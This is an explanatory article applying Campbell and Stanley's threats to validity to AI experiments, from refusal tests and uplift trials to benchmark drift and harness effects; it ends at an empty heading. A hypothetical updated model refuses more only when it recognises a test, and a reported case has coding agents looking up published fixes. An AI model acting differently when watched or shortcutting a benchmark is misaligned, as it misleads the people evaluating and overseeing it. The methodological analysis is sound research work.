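# Threats to internal and external validity in experiments on AI systems

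## Experiments on AI systems and the twelve threats to validity

An experiment changes one thing to see what happens to another. In research on artificial intelligence, the experimenter may change a model's training, swap one model for another, or give a group of people access to an AI tool. This change is called the treatment, and the outcome is usually a score. Developers, buyers and regulators then read the score as evidence that an update made a model safer, or that an assistant made programmers faster. A threat to validity is a specific reason why such a causal conclusion may be wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct.

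The standard list of threats to validity comes from research on schools. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) checked 16 experimental designs against 12 common threats. They wrote for people who test teaching methods on pupils, who grow up, get bored and remember earlier exams. Language models are very different subjects, but most of the list still applies because most of the threats come from how experimenters compare scores, regardless of what produced them.

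### Three kinds of experiment

The simplest experiment on AI systems compares two models on one benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The subjects are the models, the treatment is whatever makes one model differ from the other, and the measurement is the benchmark score. *Assessing Language Models for Salient Class Identification* (2026), a software engineering study, ran several language models on one dataset with the same inputs and scoring scripts, and set the "temperature", which governs how random a model's output is, to zero. One comparison was less well controlled because it tested an older method using a ready-trained version that other researchers had released with a different study. The researchers warned that this version might differ in details from the original set-up.

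With this kind of care, researchers can show which model scores higher under the chosen conditions, but not why. Two models from two companies differ in size, training data and much else, so the two scores alone can't support a claim that one company's safety training explains its model's higher score. Campbell and Stanley called this design the static-group comparison and objected that it provides no way to certify that the groups would have been equal without the treatment.

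A second kind of experiment gives one model the same test once before and once after a change. The model is the subject, the change (new training, a new filter, new standing instructions) is the treatment, and the test is the measurement.

In the third kind of experiment, the human uplift study, the subjects are people. The treatment is access to an AI system, and the study compares how well or how fast participants do a task with and without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes these trials, which estimate how access to AI affects human behaviour, performance or wellbeing, from benchmarks, which score a model's outputs. It also objects to the word "uplift" because it implies an improvement, when the effect may be zero or negative.

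The people without AI are the control group, which does not get the treatment but is otherwise handled the same way. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk from AI models, the control group in safety studies often has basic internet access and no AI assistance. Campbell and Stanley pointed out that a control group always does something with its time, so an experiment really compares the treatment with that activity. Search engines now build AI into their results, so people given only internet access may get AI help without looking for it, and little stops them from using a commercial chatbot at home. In either case, the study compares people who get a lot of AI help with people who get a little.

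### One model, before and after

Suppose a developer gives a model a fixed set of harmful requests, and the model refuses 62% of them. The developer applies a safety update and runs the same set again a week later, and the model refuses 74%. Did the update cause the 12-point rise?

Campbell and Stanley's notation makes the weakness of this experiment easy to see. X stands for exposure to the treatment and O for an observation, that is, a measurement. Symbols in one row belong to the same subjects, time runs from left to right, and symbols directly above one another happen at the same time. R marks subjects whom the experimenter assigned to groups by chance. The refusal test comes out as a single row:

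O<sub>1</sub>  X  O<sub>2</sub>

with O<sub>1</sub> at 62% and O<sub>2</sub> at 74%. Campbell and Stanley thought this one-group design better than measuring once after the treatment (X O) and worth doing where nothing better was possible, but they introduced it as a "bad example". Anything else that happened between the two measurements is a rival explanation of the difference.

They allowed an exception for the many physical laboratories where the experimenter can isolate the object so completely that a before-and-after comparison is good enough. A stored AI model does not change unless somebody changes it, but the exception applies only if everything else that produces the score is isolated too. That includes the harness (the software that feeds the model its test items and collects its answers), often a model judge (a second language model that grades those answers), and whatever the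 provider does on its own servers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research with language models, gives the example of a before-and-after study that spans an unannounced model update, so that the researcher compares two different systems and takes them for one. A developer testing its own stored model can isolate it much more completely than an outsider who reaches the model over the internet.

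### Internal and external validity

Campbell and Stanley divided their twelve threats between internal and external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment did in fact "make a difference in this specific experimental instance". In the refusal test, this is whether the update, and not something else, moved the score from 62% to 74%. External validity concerns how far the effect extends to other populations, settings, versions of the treatment and ways of measuring, such as whether the update would also produce more refusals in Portuguese, in long conversations, or when the person asking words the request cleverly.

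Internal validity comes first because an experiment can't be interpreted without it. Internal and external validity often conflict, though. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers repeat almost perfectly, which makes the effect of an update easier to detect. But Lin notes that this setting may also be the least like the model's ordinary use.

Campbell and Stanley held that statistics can handle the problems of internal validity, within the limits of probability, but that external validity has no neat logical solution. Strictly, an experiment demonstrates an effect only under the conditions that its groups shared, including the barometric pressure. Researchers generalise anyway by guessing which conditions matter, and they learn from experience which guesses are right. Someone who studies iron bars knows that weighing a bar does not alter it but that its position in a magnetic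 field might matter. Researchers have had little time to gain such experience with language models, and some of it is discouraging. Lin describes a study in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that models had seemed to express.

The table lists the twelve threats in the order Campbell and Stanley used in 1963. They called regression to the mean "statistical regression" and dropout "experimental mortality".

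| Threat | What it is | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | | |
| 1. History | An outside event between the two measurements | The provider adds a content filter in the same week as the update |
| 2. Maturation | A process within the subjects that runs with time | Participants in an uplift study tire during a long session |
| 3. Testing | An effect of a first test on later scores | Participants remember questions from the first test |
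| 4. Instrumentation | A change in the measuring tool or the scorers | A new model judge counts vague answers as refusals |
| 5. Regression to the mean | The drift of extreme scorers towards the average on a second measurement | Engineers retest only the requests on which the model did worst |
| 6. Selection | A difference between the groups from the start | Keen programmers choose the AI group |
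| 7. Dropout | An unequal loss of subjects from the groups | Runs that crash vanish from one model's score |
| 8. Selection–maturation interaction | Groups that change at different rates | Volunteers for the AI tool were already improving faster |
| **External** | | |
| 9. Interaction of testing and treatment | A first test that makes subjects more or less responsive to the treatment | A first test shows participants what to ask the AI for |
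| 10. Interaction of selection and treatment | An effect peculiar to the kind of subject in the study | The tool helps the novices in the study but would not help experts |
| 11. Reactive arrangements | Features of the experiment that tell subjects about the study and so change how they act | The updated model refuses more only when it recognises a test |
| 12. Multiple-treatment interference | Traces of an earlier treatment | Participants carry over what they learned with AI to tasks without it |

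### What a control group can expose

The internal threats can change a score even if the treatment has no effect. Suppose the developer also replaced the model judge between the two refusal tests, and the new judge more readily labels an answer a refusal. The change of judge might raise the score by 7 points, while the update itself raises it by 5.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 62% | 69% |
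| **Updated model** | 67% | 74% |

The developer saw two of these four cells, the 62% and the 74%, and attributed the whole 12-point difference to the update. The missing 69% comes from a frozen control, an unchanged copy of the model that the developer measures in the same way as the changed one. The frozen control rises from 62% to 69% without any update, so comparing 74% with 69% in the right-hand column gives the correct effect of 5 points.

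With people as subjects, the corresponding arrangement is the randomised control group design:

R  O<sub>1</sub>  X  O<sub>2</sub>
R  O<sub>3</sub>   –   O<sub>4</sub>

The simplest estimate of the effect is the gain in the first row minus the gain in the second, (O<sub>2</sub> − O<sub>1</sub>) − (O<sub>4</sub> − O<sub>3</sub>). With the numbers above, it is 12 − 7 = 5.

Random assignment (the R) matters because, if participants choose their own group, the keen ones may all end up in the same one. Assigning people by chance makes the groups equal within limits that can be calculated statistically, and these limits tighten as the number of people grows. Campbell and Stanley were scornful of the popular alternative, matching people on traits such as age and test scores instead of randomising. Two copies of the same model start out identical, so randomisation matters less, but it can still decide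 the order of the requests and which copy runs when. Random assignment differs from random sampling because it makes the two groups alike without showing whether either resembles people outside the study.

The four external threats work differently. Suppose the judge now stays the same, so the frozen control scores 62% both times, but the updated model shows evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises when it is being tested.

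| | Recognisable test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 62% | 62% |
| **Updated model** | 74% | 64% |

The update caused a rise of 12 points in the test, so the experiment has no internal flaw. In ordinary use, however, the update causes a rise of only 2 points. The control group does not show this difference because both copies of the model are in the left-hand column.

A little algebra covers both cases. Let X be 1 for the updated model and 0 for the old one, and let Z be 1 when some other condition is present (the new judge, or a recognisable test). Then

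score = b + uX + tZ + kXZ

where b is the starting score, u the effect of the update alone, t the effect of the other condition alone, and k the extra effect when the two coincide. When the updated model and its control both face the condition, their difference is (b + u + t + k) − (b + t) = u + k. The t cancels, which is what a control group is for. The k does not. In the first table u is 5, t is 7 and k is 0; in the second u is 2, t is 0 and k is 10. Statisticians call t a main effect and k an interaction, and Campbell and Stanley described internal and external threats in just these terms. Separating k from u takes another column of measurements, with Z at 0.

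The rule has exceptions. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, the successor to the 1963 text, point out that dropout counts as an internal threat although random assignment does not control it. Random assignment makes the groups equal at the start, but people leave afterwards, sometimes because of the treatment. Graders who know which answers came from the updated model can also favour them, and since that bias affects only one group, subtracting one group's result from the other's does not remove it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* names several further problems in uplift studies, including control participants who use AI against the rules and model updates in the middle of a study.

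### The outcome that nobody observes

Shadish and colleagues define an effect as the difference between what happened to the subjects and what would have happened to the same subjects, at the same time, without the treatment. No experiment can record the second outcome, so a control group stands in for it. They give the example of phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease that causes intellectual disability unless an infant starts a special diet within weeks of birth. No infant can both follow the diet and not follow it. Researchers can compare treated infants with other infants, or with themselves at an earlier age, but something besides the diet will differ in either comparison.

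The statistician Donald Rubin gave this idea its usual formal shape. Each subject i has two potential outcomes, Y<sub>i</sub>(1) with the treatment and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) without it, and the causal effect for that subject is

Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0).

Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. In the changed-judge example, the missing outcome is the score the old model would have had in the second week under the new judge, 69%. The developer used the first week's 62% instead, so the apparent effect splits into two parts: 74 − 62 = (74 − 69) + (69 − 62). The first part, 5 points, is the effect of the update, and the second, 7 points, is the error from using the first week's score.

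For people, randomisation gets around the problem only on average. The mean score of the group with AI minus the mean score of the group without it estimates the mean of the individual effects. It does not show the effect on any one participant, and some people may do worse even if the average effect is positive.

In an experiment on models, a developer can keep a copy of the old model and give both versions the same request in the same hour. This comes closer to observing both potential outcomes than any study of infants could, but it is still an approximation. At temperatures above zero, the same copy may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence. An outside tester can't make this comparison once the provider has withdrawn the old version.

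### From two kinds of validity to four

In 1979, Thomas Cook and Campbell divided Campbell and Stanley's two questions into four. Shadish, Cook and Campbell revised some of the boundaries between them in 2002.

*Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether treatment and outcome vary together, and how strongly. If the developer's test holds 100 requests and the two runs are treated as independent samples, a 95% confidence interval for the 12-point rise extends from about −1 to 25 points, so the rise could be noise. With 1,000 requests it extends from about 8 to 16, provided the requests are different. Lin warns against counting 1,000 answers from one model to the same prompt as answers from 1,000 independent participants, which makes the interval much narrower than it should be.

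*Internal validity* keeps its old meaning: whether the relation is causal.

*Construct validity* concerns whether the names researchers give their subjects, settings, treatments and measurements are accurate. For example, an update might teach a model to reject every message that contains the word "poison". The update would cause the model to refuse more harmful requests. But the model would also refuse a parent who asks for the poison control number because their child has swallowed bleach, so "safer" would be a poor name for the change.

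*External validity* now covers only whether the causal relation holds when people, settings, treatments and measurements vary. In 1963 it also covered whether these were labelled correctly. The newer distinction is sometimes hard to draw, and methodologists still disagree about where reactive arrangements belong.

The psychologist Lee Cronbach argued in 1982 that internal validity is trivial without the other kinds of validity. He thought that showing something made a difference once, under conditions nobody has fully described, hardly deserved the word "cause". Shadish and colleagues reply that scientists have often established effects long before naming them correctly. Psychologists, for instance, found many causal relations within behaviourism and later redescribed them in cognitive terms. This reply seems right for AI. The "poison" update is a real cause with the wrong label, and a developer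 who separated the question of whether it caused the effect from the question of what to call it would know to correct the label and keep the causal finding.

Researchers have since applied the four kinds of validity to work on AI. *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (Anglin, 2025) applies them to programs that learn from examples labelled by people, such as automatic essay graders. Construct validity is especially important for these programs, because errors in the human labels carry over into the program's grades. The same problem can affect a model judge tuned on human ratings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds a fifth principle, that outsiders should be able to see and repeat what the researchers did. It also recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the customary 0.05.

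Following any of these schemes does not guarantee that an experiment's conclusions are valid. Shadish and colleagues treat validity as a property of the conclusions people draw, not of the design, so even a randomised trial can support a false conclusion. They also don't treat their list of threats as fixed or as equally relevant everywhere. They ask three questions about any threat: how it would apply in the case at hand, whether there is evidence that it is plausible and not merely possible, and whether it works in the same direction as the observed effect. A new judge that was less likely to call an answer a refusal, for example, would have worked in the opposite direction by lowering the second score, so the update's true effect would be larger than 12 points.

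## History and maturation: changes during the test

The first two threats that Campbell and Stanley listed both arise between two measurements. *History* covers specific events other than the treatment. *Maturation* covers processes inside the subjects, such as growing older, hungrier, more tired or more bored, that happen with time and do not depend on any particular event.

Campbell and Stanley's example of history is Collier's 1940 classroom study. Students read Nazi propaganda and their attitudes changed, but France fell while they were reading, and Campbell and Stanley thought the news was a more likely cause than the propaganda. (The two admit in a footnote that Collier's real design was better, because it had a comparison group.) An event like this is a serious rival explanation only if it reached most of the subjects, and it becomes more plausible as the time between measurements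 grows.

Their example of maturation was remedial teaching. Pupils who are far behind often catch up a little through everything else that happens to them in a day, and the special course gets the credit. The same can happen with an AI tool. Suppose new help desk employees resolve 20 requests a day, receive an AI assistant, and resolve 30 a day three months later. If other new employees went from 20 to 27 in the same months without the assistant, by learning the job, the assistant accounts for only 3 of the 10 extra requests.

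### Hard cases

Experiments on AI strain these definitions. It helps to ask what changed: the surroundings, the subject or the treatment.

| Case | What changed | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| A provider silently updates the model under test | The subject, through an outside event | History |
| A shop redesigns the website that an agent has to use | The surroundings | History |
| An agent collects notes from its daily work | The subject, through its own activity | Maturation, with some stretching |
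| Participants get better at using AI | The subject | Maturation, unless the study itself gave them the practice |
| A provider updates the assistant in a human uplift study | The treatment | An unstable treatment, which a control group can't expose |

A silent update resembles maturation because it changes the subject, but the change comes from a company's action on a particular day. Lin calls this problem "version-drift confounding".

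Agents with memories are harder to classify. Many agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) write notes to a file after each job and read them before the next one, so the same model may act differently in June because of what it did in May. Notes from ordinary work resemble maturation, since Campbell and Stanley used that term for what pupils learn from their "total daily experience". The fit is imperfect because maturation strictly comes with the passage of time, and an idle agent's notes don't change. Notes from the first test belong under testing effects, and changes somebody makes to the file belong under history. An experimenter can save the file before the first test and restore it before the second, which is impossible with a person's memory.

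People's skill with AI also changes quickly. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed researchers who run human uplift studies. One of them expected a complete novice to gain little from AI, but thought the same person might use it successfully after six months of learning. Such learning is maturation if it would have happened without the study, but it is part of the treatment's effect if it happened because the study gave participants the tool. A study that lasts one afternoon will miss that part of the effect. Another interviewee complained that people confuse how well users do with a model now and how well they would do in a few years, once they have become much better at using AI. Safety researchers often want to know about this later performance, but an uplift study measures how well users do now.

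### Why a stored model does not mature

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, a stored model's weights stay the same "without human intervention". They are therefore the same for the 900th harmful request as for the first. Maturation can't explain any of the 12 points in the refusal test, as long as the model keeps no memories and each request starts a new conversation.

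Lin notes that a model may contradict its earlier answers as a conversation gets longer. This resembles fatigue, but it depends on the amount of text, not the time elapsed, and starting a new conversation ends it.

Fixed weights do not rule out history, because a model's answers depend on more than its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes how three server faults made the answers of its Claude models worse during August and early September. One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, until a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third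 sometimes excluded the most probable next word, and whether it occurred depended on irrelevant details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

The faults also affected users unevenly. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably get the same server for follow-up questions. In the same week, one tester might have received a large share of their answers from the wrong servers and another none. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. This suggests that an outside tester with a few hundred test items would have had little chance of noticing it.

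### The dispute over ChatGPT's drift

The best-known study of changes in a hosted model is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT, and found that performance had become much better on some tasks and much worse on others.

One of their tests closely resembles the refusal test. They asked the models 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June, so the share it did not answer rose from 79% to 95%. If a tester had written new safety instructions for GPT-4 that spring and measured their effect by testing whichever version was current before and after adding them, the tester could have credited the instructions with a 16-point improvement that came entirely from OpenAI's update. GPT-3.5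 changed in the opposite direction, answering 2% in March and 8% in June, so testers can't use one model's drift to predict another's.

The apparent declines received most of the attention. When GPT-4 was told to think step by step, its accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between the two tests. The share of its programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse and took the study as proof.

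*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, argued that it showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. In the original version of the study, all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" or 0% by always answering "composite", without checking any of the numbers. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The model's default answer had changed, which looked like a collapse in ability because the original test contained only primes.

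Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the 84.0% and 51.1% come from this expanded test. The June figure is about what a model would score by answering "composite" every time. The two sides used different composites, which probably explains why the March figure seems to contradict the critics. The critics had left out numbers with factors below 30, while the researchers drew theirs from all composites in a range, many of which are even or end in 5. The March version could probably spot the easy ones and guessed on the rest.

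Fewer programs worked in June because the June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With this extra text removed, 70% of the June programs passed, while the March programs stayed at 52%, so GPT-4 had become better at the programming itself.

A third task also supports the critics. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many "happy numbers" (a class of whole numbers defined by a simple calculation on their digits) lie in a given range. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 83.6% for the March version to 35.2% for the June version. Without that request, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The drop occurred almost entirely because the March version wrote out its working when asked, while the June version gave only an answer.

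The critics were right that the study does not show a loss of ability. But whether the update changed GPT-4's abilities or its habits doesn't matter for a before-and-after experiment run across those months, because either way the score changed for a reason other than the experimenter's treatment.

### Websites that change

History threatens tests of agents that use the live web even if the model doesn't change. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that 47% of 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a popular benchmark for web agents, no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions.

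Testers who repair such a benchmark can introduce new differences. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on live websites, and its creators have not kept it up to date. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that the makers of one agent dropped 55 tasks as "impossible", though many were merely hard. The makers of another rewrote tasks to make them easier, for example by asking for a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of 5. Suppose an agent completes 500 of the 643 tasks and none of the 55 that were dropped. Its score is 78% on the full set and 85% on the reduced one, a gain of 7 points without any change in the agent.

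Changes to web pages can alter the score of work that an agent has already finished. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. A model judge then checked the agents' claims against the current versions of the web pages they cited. When the judge graded the same stored outputs three times, the average score fell from 68.98% at first to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days, because prices, review counts and available dates on the cited pages had changed. This could also be called instrumentation, since the pages serve as evidence for the grading. When the researchers ran three agents afresh 30 days apart, they found no systematic decline.

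A developer who uses an old agent as the control has to run it again. If the developer instead grades the old agent's stored work today alongside a new agent's fresh work, the old agent may lose 7 or 8 points just because its work is a month old.

Even then, a redesigned website may not affect both agents equally. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web, with the same tasks and data across designs. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to design changes, and agents that read the page as text became brittle after training on a single design. If a developer trains an agent on today's version of a website and the owner then redesigns it, the trained agent's score may fall more than the untrained agent's. The difference between their scores would then mix the effects of the training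 and the redesign.

### Updates in the middle of an uplift study

In a human uplift study, the model is part of the treatment, so updating the model changes the treatment. Paskov and colleagues distinguish updates that reach all participants alike from updates that reach them unevenly. An even update may leave the comparison sound, but the study then estimates the effect of a changing product over a certain period rather than the effect of one fixed model. An uneven update threatens internal validity because participants no longer receive the same treatment.

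Suppose an assistant raises people's success rate on a task by 10 percentage points, and an updated version raises it by 20. If the update reaches everyone halfway through the study, and half of each group has done the task by then, the measured benefit will be about 15 points. That average is correct for those months but describes neither version. Suppose the study also compares novices with experts, and the provider updates the experts' accounts first. If the experts use only the new version and the novices only the old one, the experts will seem to gain 10 points more from AI, even if each version helps novices and experts equally.

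The people without AI can't reveal either problem, since they never use the model. An update therefore differs from an event like the fall of France, which would affect both groups and cancel out when they are compared. The risk is small for a task that takes an hour and much larger for a trial that lasts months.

### Running the old model again

The main safeguard against history in a test of a model is a frozen control, a model left unchanged between tests. Suppose the developer ran the first refusal test in the last week of May, when the unpatched model refused 62% of the requests, and the second in the first week of June, when the updated model refused 74%. The developer also reruns the unpatched model in June, and it refuses 66%. Something other than the update therefore accounts for 4 of the 12 points of increase, which leaves 74 − 66 = 8 points for the update.

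The other source might be a new content filter, a server fault, or luck, and the developer doesn't need to know which. With 1,000 requests per run, treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 4-point rise just includes zero. The developer should still compare 74% with 66%, because those two scores come from the same week. The interval for the 8-point effect runs from about 4 to 12 points.

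The 8-point increase is the update's effect under June's conditions, and its effect under May's may differ. Suppose the provider did add a filter, and it blocks 4% of all requests, which the old model used to answer and the updated model would have refused anyway. The update then raises refusals from 62% to 74% without the filter, or 12 points, and from 66% to 74% with it. In the algebra of the previous section, t is 4 and k is −4. Both results are correct, and a buyer should ask which one matches how they will use the model.

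### Pinned versions, stored websites and mixed runs

Testers can also try to prevent history effects through *version pinning*, which means asking the provider for a dated version of a model instead of the latest one. This protects against ordinary updates, but the protection may not last. In 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months. A version label also may not cover everything around the model. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that "the same exact model" had begun to refuse far more often while their team was designing a study, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. Several of the researchers wanted providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and to label the whole configuration, including filters and standing instructions. Such a guarantee would not have prevented Anthropic's server faults, which were unintentional. A developer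 that runs a stored model on its own machines avoids most of these problems, but the test then leaves out whatever the provider's servers add in ordinary use.

For web agents, the equivalent of pinning is testing on stored copies of websites. Xue and colleagues point out that saved pages are always incomplete, so an agent can do little except follow the recorded path. Working replicas allow more freedom, but modern websites are so hard to copy that these tests cover only a few of them. Stored copies also leave out what makes the live web difficult, including changing prices and pages that have moved.

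Some researchers therefore stay on the live web and maintain their tasks. *PersonaTrail* (2026) replays recorded runs on the live sites and keeps a task if at least three replays still reach the right page. If fewer do, it gives a capable model the answer and has it try to determine whether the task is still possible. This removes dead tasks but does not show whether a surviving task has become easier or harder. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) uses manual checks of the pages its grading relies on and archives every earlier version of its benchmark. The archive preserves the tasks and scoring rules, but not the websites as they were. *RMSWeb* (2026) acknowledges that scores on live sites drift and tests all its models within the same period. This makes comparisons among those models fairer, but not comparisons with scores that other teams published months earlier.

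Testing both models in the same week may not be enough. If the developer runs the old model in the morning and the updated one in the afternoon, and the provider switches on a filter at noon, the filter affects only the updated model. Campbell and Stanley saw this problem in laboratories that ran all the treated subjects before the controls. They recommended randomizing the order of sessions while balancing obvious influences such as the time of day and the day of the week. For the refusal test, the developer can send both models' requests in a single random order throughout the day. About half of each model's requests then come after noon, so a filter that would add 4 points if it affected every request adds about 2 to each model's score.

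Mixing the runs works only if an event affects both models alike, and server faults may not do so. The fault that produced stray Thai and Chinese characters affected Anthropic's Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. On 30 August, even a perfectly mixed comparison of the two would have pitted a model with the fault against one without it. Sticky routing adds another problem when the developer sends many requests in one session, because a single routing error can spoil all of them. Campbell and Stanley warned that subjects in the same session are exposed to the same accidents, so the statistical analysis has to account for the grouping. A thousand requests in ten sessions may carry little more information about such accidents than ten requests would. Repeating the comparison on several different days helps more than adding requests on the same day.

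## Instrumentation: changes in the measuring tools

Campbell and Stanley used *instrumentation* to mean changes in a measuring tool, or in the people doing the scoring, that produce a difference between two measurements. A spring scale stretches with use and shows a different weight for the same object. Classroom observers may be more skilful or more blasé on their second visit.

Instrumentation changes the score a subject gets for the same behavior, whereas history changes the behavior itself. In experiments on AI, researchers can often tell the two apart by saving the model's answers from the first test and scoring them again later. Suppose a provider silently updates the model judge that grades a refusal test. This is instrumentation, even though the update is an outside event on a particular day, because the saved answers now get a different score. An update to the tested model would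 not change the score of the saved answers.

The harness is harder to classify because it both shapes the answers and collects them. A new harness still counts as instrumentation because it is part of the test, not part of the change that the developer wants to study. Rescoring saved answers won't reveal its full effect, so the developer has to run the model again.

A measuring tool that makes the same errors every time does not necessarily create a false difference between scores. If an answer key contains the same errors in both tests, both scores are inaccurate. The errors become a threat to validity when someone corrects them between the tests, or when they lower one model's score more than the other's.

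### Test items and prompts

When benchmark maintainers add, repair or drop items, old scores stop being comparable with new ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports how these estimates changed after METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to different test software. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Because estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the software.

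Repairing a benchmark can matter as much as adding to it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems, are broken. If no agent could pass those tasks, an agent that solved 60% of the sound ones would score 42%. Removing the broken tasks would raise the same agent's score to 60%.

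In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 results from four benchmarks of tool calling, in which a model has to operate other software. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 results (18.5%). In one task, a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the benchmark marked it wrong because the answer key listed $1,628, which included the cancelled flights.

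The layout of a prompt can also change a score. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own software for checking safety benchmarks. For one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the software always listed the correct options first. This would raise the score of any model with a mild preference for early options, and in one early run a small Qwen model scored 100%. The researchers switched to a version with a single correct option and shuffled the order. A developer who made the same repair in the week of a model update might mistake the resulting drop in score for a sign that the update had made the model less truthful.

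### The harness and its limits

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its maker's own product. Gaps like this are hard to interpret because testers often run each combination of model and harness only once, and an agent's score can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*).

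Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared the effect of swapping harnesses with the variation between repeat runs of the same harness. They ran seven models in three harnesses on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another software benchmark. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and the minimal mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, averaged over four models. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found modest differences, of 0 to 8 points within a model, and only the largest was clearly more than noise.

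But the harness did matter for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two. This deficit coincided with answers being cut off at the output length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, though on only 45 tasks. A tester who extrapolated from one of these models to the other would have gotten the direction of OpenCode's effect wrong.

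A harness can also be incompatible with the grading software. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses, two of which gave agents a different version of the program Node than the grader used. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt part of the project with the harness's version, and the grader then crashed. A harness's time limit can also change how an agent works, even when it doesn't end the attempt. The third harness stopped any command after 30 seconds, so agents moved long jobs into the background and spent time waiting for them.

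Agents' access to information is another setting. The coding company Cursor found that agents often looked up a published fix instead of working one out. When it closed off the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The restrictions widened the gap between the two models from 12.4 to 19 points.

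### Computing resources

An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory and processing power, and the tester decides how much it gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest limits.

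The success rate rose for two reasons. The strictest setting treated each task's recommended memory as both the guaranteed amount and the maximum, so the system shut down an agent's workspace if its memory use exceeded that amount even briefly. These infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. With three times the recommended resources, they affected 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. With still more resources, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points because agents could now use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

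On one statistics task, some models started by installing a standard set of packages and ran out of memory before writing a line of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed little memory. The memory limit on that task favours models that use less memory, so it can change the models' ranking as well as their average score. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

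Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a separate, higher maximum, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. Resource limits are unlikely to explain the result of the refusal test, because the model answers short requests and runs no programs.

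### Answer extraction and analysis

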